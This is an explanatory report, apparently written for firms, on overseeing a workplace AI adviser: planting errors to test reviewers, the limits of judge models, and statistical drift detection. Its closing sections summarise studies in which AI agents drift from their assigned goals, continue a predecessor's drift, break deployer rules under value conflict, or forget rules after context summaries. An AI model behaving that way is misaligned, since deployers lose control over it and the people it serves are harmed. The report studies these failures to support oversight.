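With only 20 tests this is a rough figure, and the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. In the same quarter the reviewers found six genuine serious breaches. If they catch genuine breaches as often as planted ones, the number among the outputs they read was about:

6 / 0.60 = 10

So the reviewers caught six serious breaches and missed about four. The uncertainty in the catch rate alone means that the total in the outputs they read could be anywhere from about 8 to 15. They read a fifth of the high-stakes outputs, so the estimate for all high-stakes outputs that quarter is about 50 serious breaches. The true number in this invented example is 45, but multiplying the six known breaches by five would have given an estimate of only 30.

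Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. If reviewers caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%. The company could plant 100 in 15 months at the same pace, but the estimate would be reliable only if the reviewers and their way of working stayed much the same.

The manager must also account for false alarms. In the *EduPanel* study, experts wrongly doubted about 10% of the AI's sound scores. At that rate, the company's reviewers would flag about 59 sound outputs in the quarter along with the six real breaches. A second person has to check every flag, or the calculation will include false alarms as breaches.

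A second reviewer could also raise the catch rate. If two people each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In practice they will probably miss some of the same subtle errors, so the gain will be smaller. EDPS describes two versions of this check. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can judge without seeing each other's verdicts, which reduces the risk that the first verdict becomes another anchor.

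*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes counting the planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss. The invented company can do this by adding its altered outputs before the automatic checks run. If software catches 5 of 20 flaws and people catch 9 of the remaining 15, the whole process catches 70% of the flaws and people catch 60% of those that reach them.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

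All of this depends on planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers catch only 30% of real breaches, the six they found imply 20 in the sample, not 10.

Planted errors may be too easy to catch. A manager who invents a breach tends to think of a clear one and may write it in a style that stands out from the rest of the letter. Dong and colleagues used only errors that experts could verify from the video, and the catch rate still rose from 29% for the smallest errors to 55% for the largest. Reviewers also pay more attention when they know that tests are under way. This is good for the company, but the catch rate they measure won't apply once the tests stop.

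Missing information is especially easy to overlook. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together they found all but seven, and Litvak had made each of those seven by deleting something instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may do better, but a test that contains only false statements can't show whether they do. Some of the company's planted errors should therefore be omissions, such as a letter that leaves out the €10 payment or a contract opinion that skips a clause.

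Planted errors can also be too hard to catch, or not be errors at all. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of the 34 scores they had altered because those turned out not to be valid tests. Genuine faults often come with clues that a single altered letter lacks. For example, a bad edit to the adviser's instructions may spoil forty letters in the same way, and a reviewer who misses the error in the first may notice it in the fifth.

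The company could reuse its own past breaches with the names and details changed. These are more realistic than invented ones, but somebody has already managed to find them. Breaches nobody has noticed may be harder to catch, so it is safer to treat the catch rate as optimistic and to report separate rates for obvious errors, subtle errors and omissions.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

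Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to EDPS. The rate alone does not show whether officers agreed because the system was usually right or because they had stopped checking it.

Suppose four recruiters at the invented company each receive 500 recommendations.

| Recruiter | Wrong recommendations received | Recommendations overridden | Override rate | Wrong ones among those overridden |
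|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25 | 25 | 5% | 20 |
| Ben | 25 | 25 | 5% | 1 |
| Clara | 5 | 5 | 1% | 5 |
| David | 25 | 5 | 1% | 5 |

Anna and Ben have the same override rate, but Anna catches most of the errors while Ben does no better than chance. Clara and David also have the same rate as each other, but David has let 20 errors through, while Clara has caught every one because the adviser made few mistakes on her vacancies. A manager who saw only the override rates would probably worry about Clara and not about Ben.

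A high override rate, like a low one, does not show whether reviewers are catching the AI's errors. The professionals in the Commission's experiment often rejected the AI's choice, but doing so did not improve their decisions. Sometimes they overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred. The experts in *EduPanel* revised their own scores almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when its score was a planted error (21%), so counting revisions would have revealed very little about whether they had noticed the errors.

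The company needs to measure separately how often recruiters reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject sound ones. It can measure the first rate by planting errors. For the second, someone who hasn't seen the recruiter's decision can assess a sample of the overridden recommendations and a sample of the accepted ones. Neither rate shows whether recruiters override the adviser more often against women than against men, so the company still has to compare the recruiters' final decisions by group.

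## Can another AI model do the reviewing?

A judge model, which scores another model's outputs against written criteria, could read all 20,000 outputs the invented company produces each month, a job that would take people 2,000 hours. But the judge also makes mistakes, and across that many outputs even a small error rate produces more false alarms than the reviewers have time to read.

### How a judge model works

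To check a reply about a late order, the software sends the judge the draft, the context (the customer's letter and the delivery date) and a written criterion, such as "Does the reply tell the customer that she can claim €10?" The judge returns a verdict of pass, fail or not applicable, with a short reason. The software stores the verdict, the reason and the judge's version, and sends the failures to a person.

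People then score a sample of the same outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include outputs that the judge passed, or the company will find the judge's false alarms but not the departures it missed.

A judge model's reason helps the reviewer find the fault, but it doesn't prove that the verdict is right. In Dussert's tests of four small models, a judge sometimes described a violation correctly and then marked the reply as compliant. Another model, Mistral 7B, gave reasons that clearly supported its scores 92.7% of the time, but it did little better than chance on cases with known answers.

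### A checklist tested on 49 cases

Dussert's judges are part of GOVLLM, free software that scores an AI system's replies for compliance while people use the system. A company can assign a different judge to each criterion. If several judges score the same reply and their scores differ by more than a set amount, the software refers the reply to a person. A person must approve a new model before it goes into use, and the software suspends the model if its scores later fall too far. Dussert has not tested the suspension step on a system in real use.

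Each criterion has four yes/no questions. Three of the five criteria apply directly to advice at work.

| Criterion | The reply should not | The reply should |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Present claims as coming from a human or a human expert | Admit limits that matter to the decision; separate facts from estimates; on health, legal or financial matters, suggest checking or asking a professional |
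| Non-manipulation | Use false urgency, fear or social pressure; exploit distress, ignorance or money trouble | Present the options in a balanced way; avoid making the user too dependent on the AI |
| Human oversight | Present conclusions as final where an expert should remain responsible; recommend or trigger an irreversible step with no human check | Recommend human validation before high-impact decisions; give enough reasons and sources for a person to correct it |

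In one test case, an unemployed man in debt asks whether to invest in cryptocurrency. The reply tells him that he may miss a unique opportunity if he doesn't act now, and it fails all four questions on manipulation.

Dussert wrote the questions and labelled the 49 cases, so the "human" answers are one person's. Average agreement across the four judges and three question orders was 55.7% for transparency, 59.1% for human oversight and 67.7% for non-manipulation. Each criterion had ten cases or fewer, so the margin of error on one judge's score could be close to 30 percentage points. The judges were models small enough to run on a laptop, and larger ones may do much better.

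Assigning each criterion to the judge that had done best on it raised overall agreement to 72.6%, from 69.1% for the best single judge. This gain is less impressive than it looks because Dussert chose the judges and measured the result on the same cases, so the combination could not have scored lower than the best single judge.

### What a flag is worth

A single agreement figure hides the difference between missing a departure and raising a false alarm. Three other figures separate them:

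- Sensitivity is the share of real departures that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real departures.

Suppose the invented company's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that 400 of the month's 20,000 outputs depart from a declared principle.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
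| Departures | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Sound outputs | 980 | 18,620 | 19,600 |
| Total | 1,340 | 18,660 | 20,000 |

The precision is 360 / 1,340, or about 27%, so nearly three flags in four are false alarms. False alarms outnumber the real departures flagged because there are 49 times as many sound outputs as faulty ones. Precision would be lower still for a judge with the same error rates that looked only for serious breaches. It would flag 1,017 outputs, of which 18 would be serious breaches.

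Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because this judge scores 94.9% and passing everything unread would score 98%.

The flags are still useful, because the 1,340 flagged outputs contain 360 departures, while 1,340 outputs chosen at random would contain about 27. However, reading the flagged outputs takes 134 hours, and the company spends only 80 hours a month on all its reviews. Raising the judge's specificity to 99% would cut the flags to 556 and raise precision to about 65%. Raising its sensitivity to 99% instead would find 36 more departures but raise precision only to about 29%.

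Precision measured in a test may not hold in use, because it depends on how common the problem is. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring software from IBM that identifies the risks of a particular use, checks prompts and replies for them, and reports incidents. It also detects "drift", but in this paper the word means that users' questions stray outside the intended subject, not that the adviser's behaviour changes. The software might detect recruiters asking the hiring adviser about their own pensions, but not the adviser becoming harsher towards applicants.

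| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge scores each question's relevance from 0 to 10 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| A model classifies it using examples generated for the subject | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| A model classifies it using fixed examples | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

A model given no examples classed every question as relevant, including those the researchers wrote to fall outside the intended subject, software development. All the test questions were synthetic.

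Recall (another name for sensitivity) equals accuracy in every row. This always happens when recall is averaged over relevant and irrelevant questions in proportion to their numbers, so 0.86 is probably not the share of stray questions that the monitor caught. If the monitor classified 86% of each kind correctly, and 2% of questions were stray, only about 11% of its alarms would be for stray questions.

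### Recovering the true rate

The invented company's judge flags 6.7% of outputs, over three times the true departure rate. The company can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates. The flags consist of the departures it catches and the sound outputs it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

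= (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. The correction estimates how many outputs are faulty but doesn't identify which ones.

The raw flag rate also understates changes. If the departure rate doubled to 4%, the judge would flag 8.4% of outputs, only a quarter more than before. The formula would correctly convert 8.4% to 4%.

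The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have labelled. When departures are rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the estimated rate of departures. If 6.7% of outputs are flagged, a specificity of 94% would imply a true rate of 0.8%, while 96% would imply 3.1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Suppose people label 2,000 sound outputs and 100 departures to measure the judge's error rates. The 95% interval for the company's true rate would run from about 0.8% to 3.2%. If they ignored the judge and labelled 2,100 random outputs instead, the interval would be narrower, from about 1.4% to 2.6%.

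This problem generally arises when faults are rare. By the same formula, if the true departure rate is 2%, a judge that catches 90% of departures must also pass nearly 99% of sound outputs to improve on the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons. The invented company should therefore estimate its departure rate from the random human sample and use the judge mainly to find departures.

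The correction can also become unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than one, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the formula divides by 0.1 and so multiplies any error in the flag rate by ten.

### Favouring its own family

If the adviser and the judge come from the same provider, the judge may be too lenient, even when it answers precise yes/no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this bias with criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the judge had written it. On coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, although it made few errors overall.

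Hiding the author's name doesn't help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias. The bias may come from familiarity with the style. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older open models and found that judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Their own family's wording was also about twice as predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

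Dussert found no such favouritism, but compared the score each judge gave its own replies with the scores it gave other models' replies. That comparison doesn't separate bias from differences in quality. The model that seemed to mark its own replies most harshly also wrote the replies with the lowest average score. Awuni and colleagues found that one model family looked unbiased on a comparison of this kind but had a clear bias once they held the answers fixed and changed the judge.

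Using a judge from another model family helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Using another family also raises a privacy concern, because a second provider may now receive applicants' résumés. Dussert avoids this by running small models on the company's own machines, but those models performed poorly. The company may have to remove names and health details before it sends anything to a stronger judge.

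### Sensitivity to wording and order

A judge's verdict can depend on how the question is presented. When Dussert rearranged the four questions on data privacy, the best overall judge's agreement fell from 77.5% to 52.5%. When limited to plain true/false answers, small models tended to answer "true", meaning compliant, even when the reply broke the rule.

When a judge compares two drafts, their order can also affect which one it picks. Awuni and colleagues showed judges the same two answers in both orders, and in 55.4% of cases the judge picked a different winner the second time. A company that needs such comparisons should run both orders and treat a reversal as undecided. For ordinary compliance checks, it can avoid the problem by having the judge assess one output at a time.

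Asking the judge one question at a time would remove the effect of question order, but Pombal and colleagues found that it led to slightly more self-preference than asking all the questions together. Neither format is clearly better, so the company should try both on outputs that people have already labelled, keep the wording that works better, and test it again after any edit.

Adding labelled examples to the instructions may help too. With five examples per criterion, agreement rose by 5 to 12 points for three of Dussert's judges. It barely changed overall for the fourth, which got much better on one criterion and much worse on another.

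### Sharing the adviser's mistakes

Suppose the adviser marks down an applicant for a career break, and the reviewing model also treats continuous experience as an obvious advantage. The reviewing model will approve the rejection and give a sensible-sounding reason. More checks by similar models won't reveal the fault.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate reviewer may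 therefore make fewer mistakes, but those it still makes may be no more independent of the adviser's.

A panel of judges is less independent than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives:

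effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. People often disagree about these sentences too, so judges might do better with clear workplace rules. In *SynthAVE*, a panel did outperform each of its members, although its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

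Using a different kind of model doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that the two kinds' errors on written criteria were correlated.

Dussert's rule of sending disagreements to a person is sensible, but the company also has to sample outputs that every judge passed. It can give the judge the current refund law or the agreed ruling on career breaks, so that the judge relies less on its training. The company should also plant errors among the outputs the judge checks, as in tests of human reviewers. Otherwise it will struggle to measure the judge's sensitivity, because a random sample of 200 passed outputs would contain a missed departure less than half the time.

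### When the judge changes

An upgrade to the judge can look like a change in the adviser. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), researchers replaced the judge, Mistral Small 3.1, with version 3.2 and changed nothing else. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selected top group changed.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges across five version updates on student essays. The researchers had predicted that an update would change how strict a judge was but not how well it agreed with human markers. In four of the five updates, agreement clearly changed as well. The changes went in no consistent direction, so a company can't apply a standard adjustment on the assumption that newer models are stricter.

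Suppose an update lowers the specificity of the invented company's judge from 95% to 93%. The judge now flags 1,732 outputs a month instead of 1,340. If the company still uses the old error rates, the correction formula gives a departure rate of 4.3%, even though the adviser is as good as before.

The company should keep the judge on one version where the provider allows it, and have it score the same set of human-labelled outputs each month. If its verdicts on those outputs change by more than the normal variation between runs, the judge has changed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts vary between runs even when the version is fixed, so the company needs to run the set several times at the start to measure the normal variation. It also needs new human labels when the adviser's model changes. Kim and colleagues advise measuring errors separately for each pairing of judge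 and model, because a judge that was accurate on the old adviser's letters may miss faults in the new one's.

### Which checks to hand over

A judge is most useful when the answer is in the text it receives and a person can verify it quickly. It is least useful when the question calls for a value judgement or when the adviser and the judge are likely to make the same mistake. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on medical criteria about communication than on those about accuracy, which is a reason to be cautious about a judge's ratings of tone.

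| Check | Judge model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply mention the €10? | Checks every relevant reply | Checks a sample of passes and failures |
| Does the contract opinion quote the clause correctly? | Compares every quotation with the contract | Decides whether the clause supports the advice |
| Is this a new kind of question? | Flags it | Decides whether the approval should cover it |
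| Does a refusal comply with refund law? | Flags doubtful replies, using the current law | Decides each flagged case and samples the rest |
| Does the letter treat a grieving customer fairly? | At most, helps to choose letters for review | Decides |
| Should the company reject this applicant? | May give an additional warning | Reads the application and decides |
| Is a breach serious enough to suspend the adviser? | None | The oversight manager decides |

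Parts of the first two checks need no AI, since ordinary software can search for an amount or match a quotation. A low error rate wouldn't be enough to remove the person from the last three, because someone has to answer for the decision. Dussert describes GOVLLM's scores as statistical estimates that should not replace a formal legal audit where the stakes are high.

The company would still need its 800 human reviews, which measure the departure rate and cover the high-stakes outputs. Reading every flag would add 134 hours a month, nearly another full-time job. If it doesn't have the staff for that, it could read a random third of the flags in about 45 hours, and those would contain about 120 departures. It could also start with the criteria that produce few false alarms and rewrite the others before relying on them.

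Reviewers should see the flagged outputs mixed with some that the judge passed, and they should not see the judge's verdicts. Otherwise they may anchor on the judge's answer, as the Greek teachers anchored on a wrong score.

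## How can a firm detect drift away from its principles?

Reviewers and judge models decide whether a single output meets a standard. To detect drift, the invented company has to compare outputs from different dates. A rise in failures between March and June can have different causes that need different responses.

### Four changes that can look alike

A sudden change in the letters usually follows an update, such as the provider replacing the model or a colleague editing the instructions. A gradual change can't be traced to a single date. Suppose the company's adviser looks up old complaint letters and uses them as examples for new ones. If a few of the old letters are curt, the adviser writes more curt letters, staff send them, and these join the file that the adviser copies from.

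The adviser's behaviour can also change within one long conversation. After three hours, a contract manager may get advice the adviser would not have given in the first five minutes, while a colleague who opens a new conversation gets the usual advice. Finally, staff may start asking different kinds of questions, while the adviser answers each kind as well as before.

| Change | At the invented company | How to find it |
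|---|---|---|
| Sudden, after an update | The €10 payment disappears from letters on the day the provider switches models | Run the reference cases before and after |
| Gradual, in live use | Letters become slightly less candid each month | Score a random sample every week and add up the excess failures |
| Within one long conversation | After forty messages, the adviser stops applying a rule it applied at the start | Put reference cases at the end of long conversations |
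| In the questions only | More complaints involve injuries | Compare failure rates within each kind of question |

A change in the mix of questions is the easiest change to mistake for drift. Suppose that in March 80% of complaints concern late deliveries, where 1% of replies fail, and 20% concern injuries, where 6% fail. The overall failure rate is 2%. By June half the complaints concern injuries, and the overall rate is 3.5%, though the rate for each type of complaint is unchanged. If the company applies June's rates to March's mix of complaints, it gets 2% again. More customers are still getting bad replies, so the company should ask whether the adviser ought to handle injury complaints at all, rather than spend time looking for a faulty update.

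### What text similarity can and cannot show

Many monitoring products measure how much recent text differs from older text. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes one method. Software turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It sorts the baseline texts into perhaps ten clusters and records the share in each. It then assigns each new text to the nearest cluster and compares the new shares with the old ones, using a measure that is zero when the shares are identical. Several of the researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, and embedding models have changed since 2023. The method still shows that this kind of score measures changes in the mix of texts.

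The score is a reasonable way to spot new kinds of question, but it is poor at detecting an abandoned principle. Suppose the company's letters about late orders change from "you can claim €10" to "you cannot claim €10". The subject and nearly all the words are the same, so the letters will probably stay in the same cluster and the score will barely move. If a warehouse floods, many of that month's letters will be about water damage and the score will jump, although every letter may still be consistent with the company's promises.

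More elaborate measures have the same limitation. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, measure how much each message in an exchange helps predict the next. They point out that a system can stay coherent by this measure while doing the wrong task, and they have not yet tested whether the measure detects drift in practice.

Other tools check only whether the provider has changed the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks, over more than four months, on 189 services that give customers access to a model. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect more stability because anyone can download the model. They asked two providers about the changes. Both declined to give details, and one said it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change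 Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that uses questions for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because even a tiny change in the model alters how often it gives each one. A company could run a check like this every day and rerun its reference cases whenever the result changes.

### Rerunning the reference cases

Reference cases can show whether a principle has gone, because somebody agreed beforehand what a good output must contain. Chishti and colleagues set out a procedure for using such cases when a model changes:

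1. The deployer writes measurable rules for what the model must do.
2. It groups its test cases by the risk they cover.
3. It runs each case several times on the new version and logs the model's name and the time.
4. It compares each group with that group's own threshold, and holds the update for review if any group falls short.
5. It changes the instructions or the workflow, or returns to a fallback, and tests again.

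In Chishti and colleagues' example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every output correctly and commit no security violations. Each group of tasks needs its own threshold because a new version can be better overall and still fail on tasks that the old version handled well. When they tried the procedure on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, results were stable for database and login code but varied a lot for tasks that produced structured data. They ran the trial by hand and set the thresholds by intuition, so the trial shows that the procedure can find problems but not how many it misses.

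Suppose the provider announces a new model and the invented company runs its 200 reference cases on both versions.

| Group | Cases | Failures before | New failures | Repairs | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 80 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Complaints | 80 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Contracts | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Failures have risen from 4 to 12, which could still be chance. Since both versions answered the same cases, only the 12 cases whose result changed help to settle the matter. If the two versions were equally good, each of those 12 would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2:

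p = 2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² = 158 / 4,096 ≈ 0.04

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get 10, 11 or 12 new failures out of 12 changed cases, and the 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. If nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. If the company had treated the results as two unrelated samples of 200 instead of as pairs, a comparable exact test would have given about 7%.

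The p-value depends on the numbers of new failures and repairs, not just the total number of failures. Eight new failures and no repairs would also take the company from 4 failures to 12, with a p-value of about 0.008, while 12 new failures and 4 repairs would give about 0.08. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test, which checks only whether the new model is worse. This would halve the company's p-value to about 0.02. The company should choose a one-sided or two-sided test before it sees the results.

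A low p-value is a reason to look harder, but an update can be unsafe even when the p-value is high. Five new failures and one repaired case would double the failures from 4 to 8 and still give a p of 0.22. If even one new failure is a recommendation to reject an applicant because she is pregnant, the company should hold the update whatever the p-value. Here, staff read the eight new failures among the complaints and find that every letter leaves out the €10. They strengthen that instruction and then rerun all 200 cases, because the change may have broken something else.

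Some test results will change even if the model doesn't. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice and should have rejected them all. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. On the sound versions of those items, it gave the same verdict every time. The firm should therefore run the same test twice on the current adviser before an update, to learn how many results change without one.

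The company can also run each case five times and count the case as failed if at least three runs fail. A case that fails one run in ten by chance would then count as a failure less than 1% of the time. But the rule can hide a real decline. A case that used to pass every time and now fails two runs in five on average would still count as a pass about two times in three. So the company should keep the number of failed runs for each case, and for serious breaches it should treat one failed run as a failure. Running 200 cases five times still gives the McNemar test 200 pairs, not 1,000.

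Some reference cases should come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the candidate's sex. Suppose the company has 100 pairs of applications and a cut-off score of 70. At approval, only the man reached 70 in three pairs, and only the woman did in three others. After the update, only the man reaches 70 in nine pairs, and only the woman does in one. The same test gives a p of about 0.02. The company also doesn't have to decide what score each applicant deserves, because it only has to agree that sex should make no difference.

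Reference cases go out of date as laws change and customers complain about new things. Staff who know the cases also tend to adjust the instructions until those cases pass, which may not improve the rest of the adviser's work. The company could replace 50 of its 200 cases each year, drawing new ones from recent complaints and near misses, and hide some of them from the people who edit the instructions. It should run every new case on the current version straight away, to give a baseline for the next update. Chishti and colleagues say that nobody yet has a principled way to tell whether a set of cases like this covers enough.

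### Adding up small rises in live use

Reference cases only cover situations somebody thought of, so the company also needs scores from live work. Suppose reviewers score 200 random outputs a week and expect four departures from principle, based on past experience. A simple alarm would go off when a week's count is more than three standard deviations above four. For counts like these, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, or 2, so the limit is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. An adviser could get steadily worse for weeks without any weekly count going above 10.

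A cumulative sum picks up this kind of change by carrying the excess forward from week to week:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the number of departures found this week, and the S on the right is last week's total. The allowance k is somewhat higher than the expected weekly count, so an ordinary week reduces the total. S can't go below zero, because otherwise a long run of good weeks would leave a negative total that hid later drift.

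The company chooses k based on how large a change it wants to detect. For a doubling from 4 to 8, the usual formula for counts gives k = (8 − 4) / ln(8 / 4), or about 5.8. The company decides to investigate when S goes above 8.

| Week | Departures found | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 5.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 + 8 − 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.4 + 7 − 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 3.6 + 9 − 5.8 | 6.8 |
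| 5 | 8 | 6.8 + 8 − 5.8 | 9.0 |

The alarm comes in week five, although no week had more than nine departures. Reviewers found 38 over the five weeks, compared with the 20 they would have expected.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. If the adviser stayed at four departures a week, a threshold of 4 would produce a false alarm about once every year and a half on average, and a threshold of 8 about once in thirty years. With this k, each extra point on the threshold roughly doubles the average time between false alarms. If departures doubled, a threshold of 4 would take only two or three weeks on average to raise the alarm, and a threshold of 8 four or five. Even with a threshold of 8, a company with twenty such charts, one for each principle, would get a false alarm from one of them about every year and a half.

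*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of monitoring back to work by Page in 1954 and likewise describes a threshold that limits false alarms under normal conditions. *KAISEN* (2026) tried three thresholds on 48 simulated runs of medical risk models, and none detected the change in every run. It recommends no default threshold and says a hospital should first decide how many false alarms it can accept, then calibrate the threshold on its own patients. It also warns against aiming for no false alarms, because a degraded model would go on scoring patients while the staff waited.

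The expected count has to be the number of departures that reviewers normally find, not the true number. A stricter reviewer or an updated judge model will raise S even if the adviser hasn't changed. When the alarm goes off, the company should rescore some older outputs and compare each kind of question separately before concluding that the adviser has got worse.

### Why an adviser's conduct drifts

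Most research on the causes of drift deals with goal drift, in which an AI agent moves away from the aim in its standing instructions while it works. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received news articles and emails that favoured the other aim but contained no order to switch. The drift score compared each agent's investments with those in a run without these messages, so an agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned aim without the messages, and 60% with them, scored 0.2.

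When the instructions stated only the aim, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's only goal, and that it should ignore the other goal completely, reduced the drift substantially.

The agents had more trouble returning to their main aim after pursuing a temporary one. They drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted, and they were worse at selling shares that no longer suited the main aim than at avoiding unsuitable new purchases. The invented company could have the same problem if it told the adviser to withhold goodwill payments for a week during a product recall. In a conversation that started that week, the adviser might keep withholding them after the week ended.

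Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for drift. A long stretch of meaningless text mostly caused much less drift than a long temporary phase, which counts against the idea that agents simply lose track of distant instructions. When the researchers filled the history with nonsense replies in the agent's name, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The researchers also tested whether some models are better at reminding themselves of the main aim during the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over a run that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, and Claude drifted more when it took over from GPT-4o mini, but most of these differences weren't statistically significant either.

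Newer models resist pressure better but can continue a drift that another model began. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), nearly every newer model kept to its aim through 30 rounds of the same fund simulation. When they took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 kept to its aim consistently across the tests. Most of the models recovered well in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends considerably on the task. The finding is still a reason not to give a new adviser its predecessor's letters to copy.

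Menon and colleagues also changed the aim in the standing instructions halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old aim. So if the invented company revises a principle, its staff should start new conversations, because the adviser may not apply the revision in existing ones.

A model can also stop following an instruction that conflicts with values it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents twelve tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated login check, while the code contained comments in favour of more security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. The agents rarely drifted when the rule was reversed to favour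 security. Learned values don't always protect people, though, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted from a rule that required it to anonymise personal data.

A deployer can't count on an adviser to follow a lawful principle that conflicts with the model's own leanings, even if a security team might be glad that GPT-5 mini disobeyed. The invented company has ranked candour about a customer's own purchase above commercial confidentiality. Its adviser might mention the known fault in the first few letters, then start leaving it out after reading enough internal emails about confidentiality. Saebo and colleagues conclude that a compliance check at the start is not enough. All these experiments used models that providers have since superseded, and most applied heavier pressure than an ordinary office would.

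### Rules that disappear from long conversations

A rule can drop out of a long conversation even when nobody pushes against it. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software often replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a short summary. The summary usually keeps the state of the task but may leave out a rule that someone mentioned at the beginning.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often this leads to a violation. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a lot of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. While the rule was in view, none of the seven models broke it. After a summary, they broke it in 30% of tests, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

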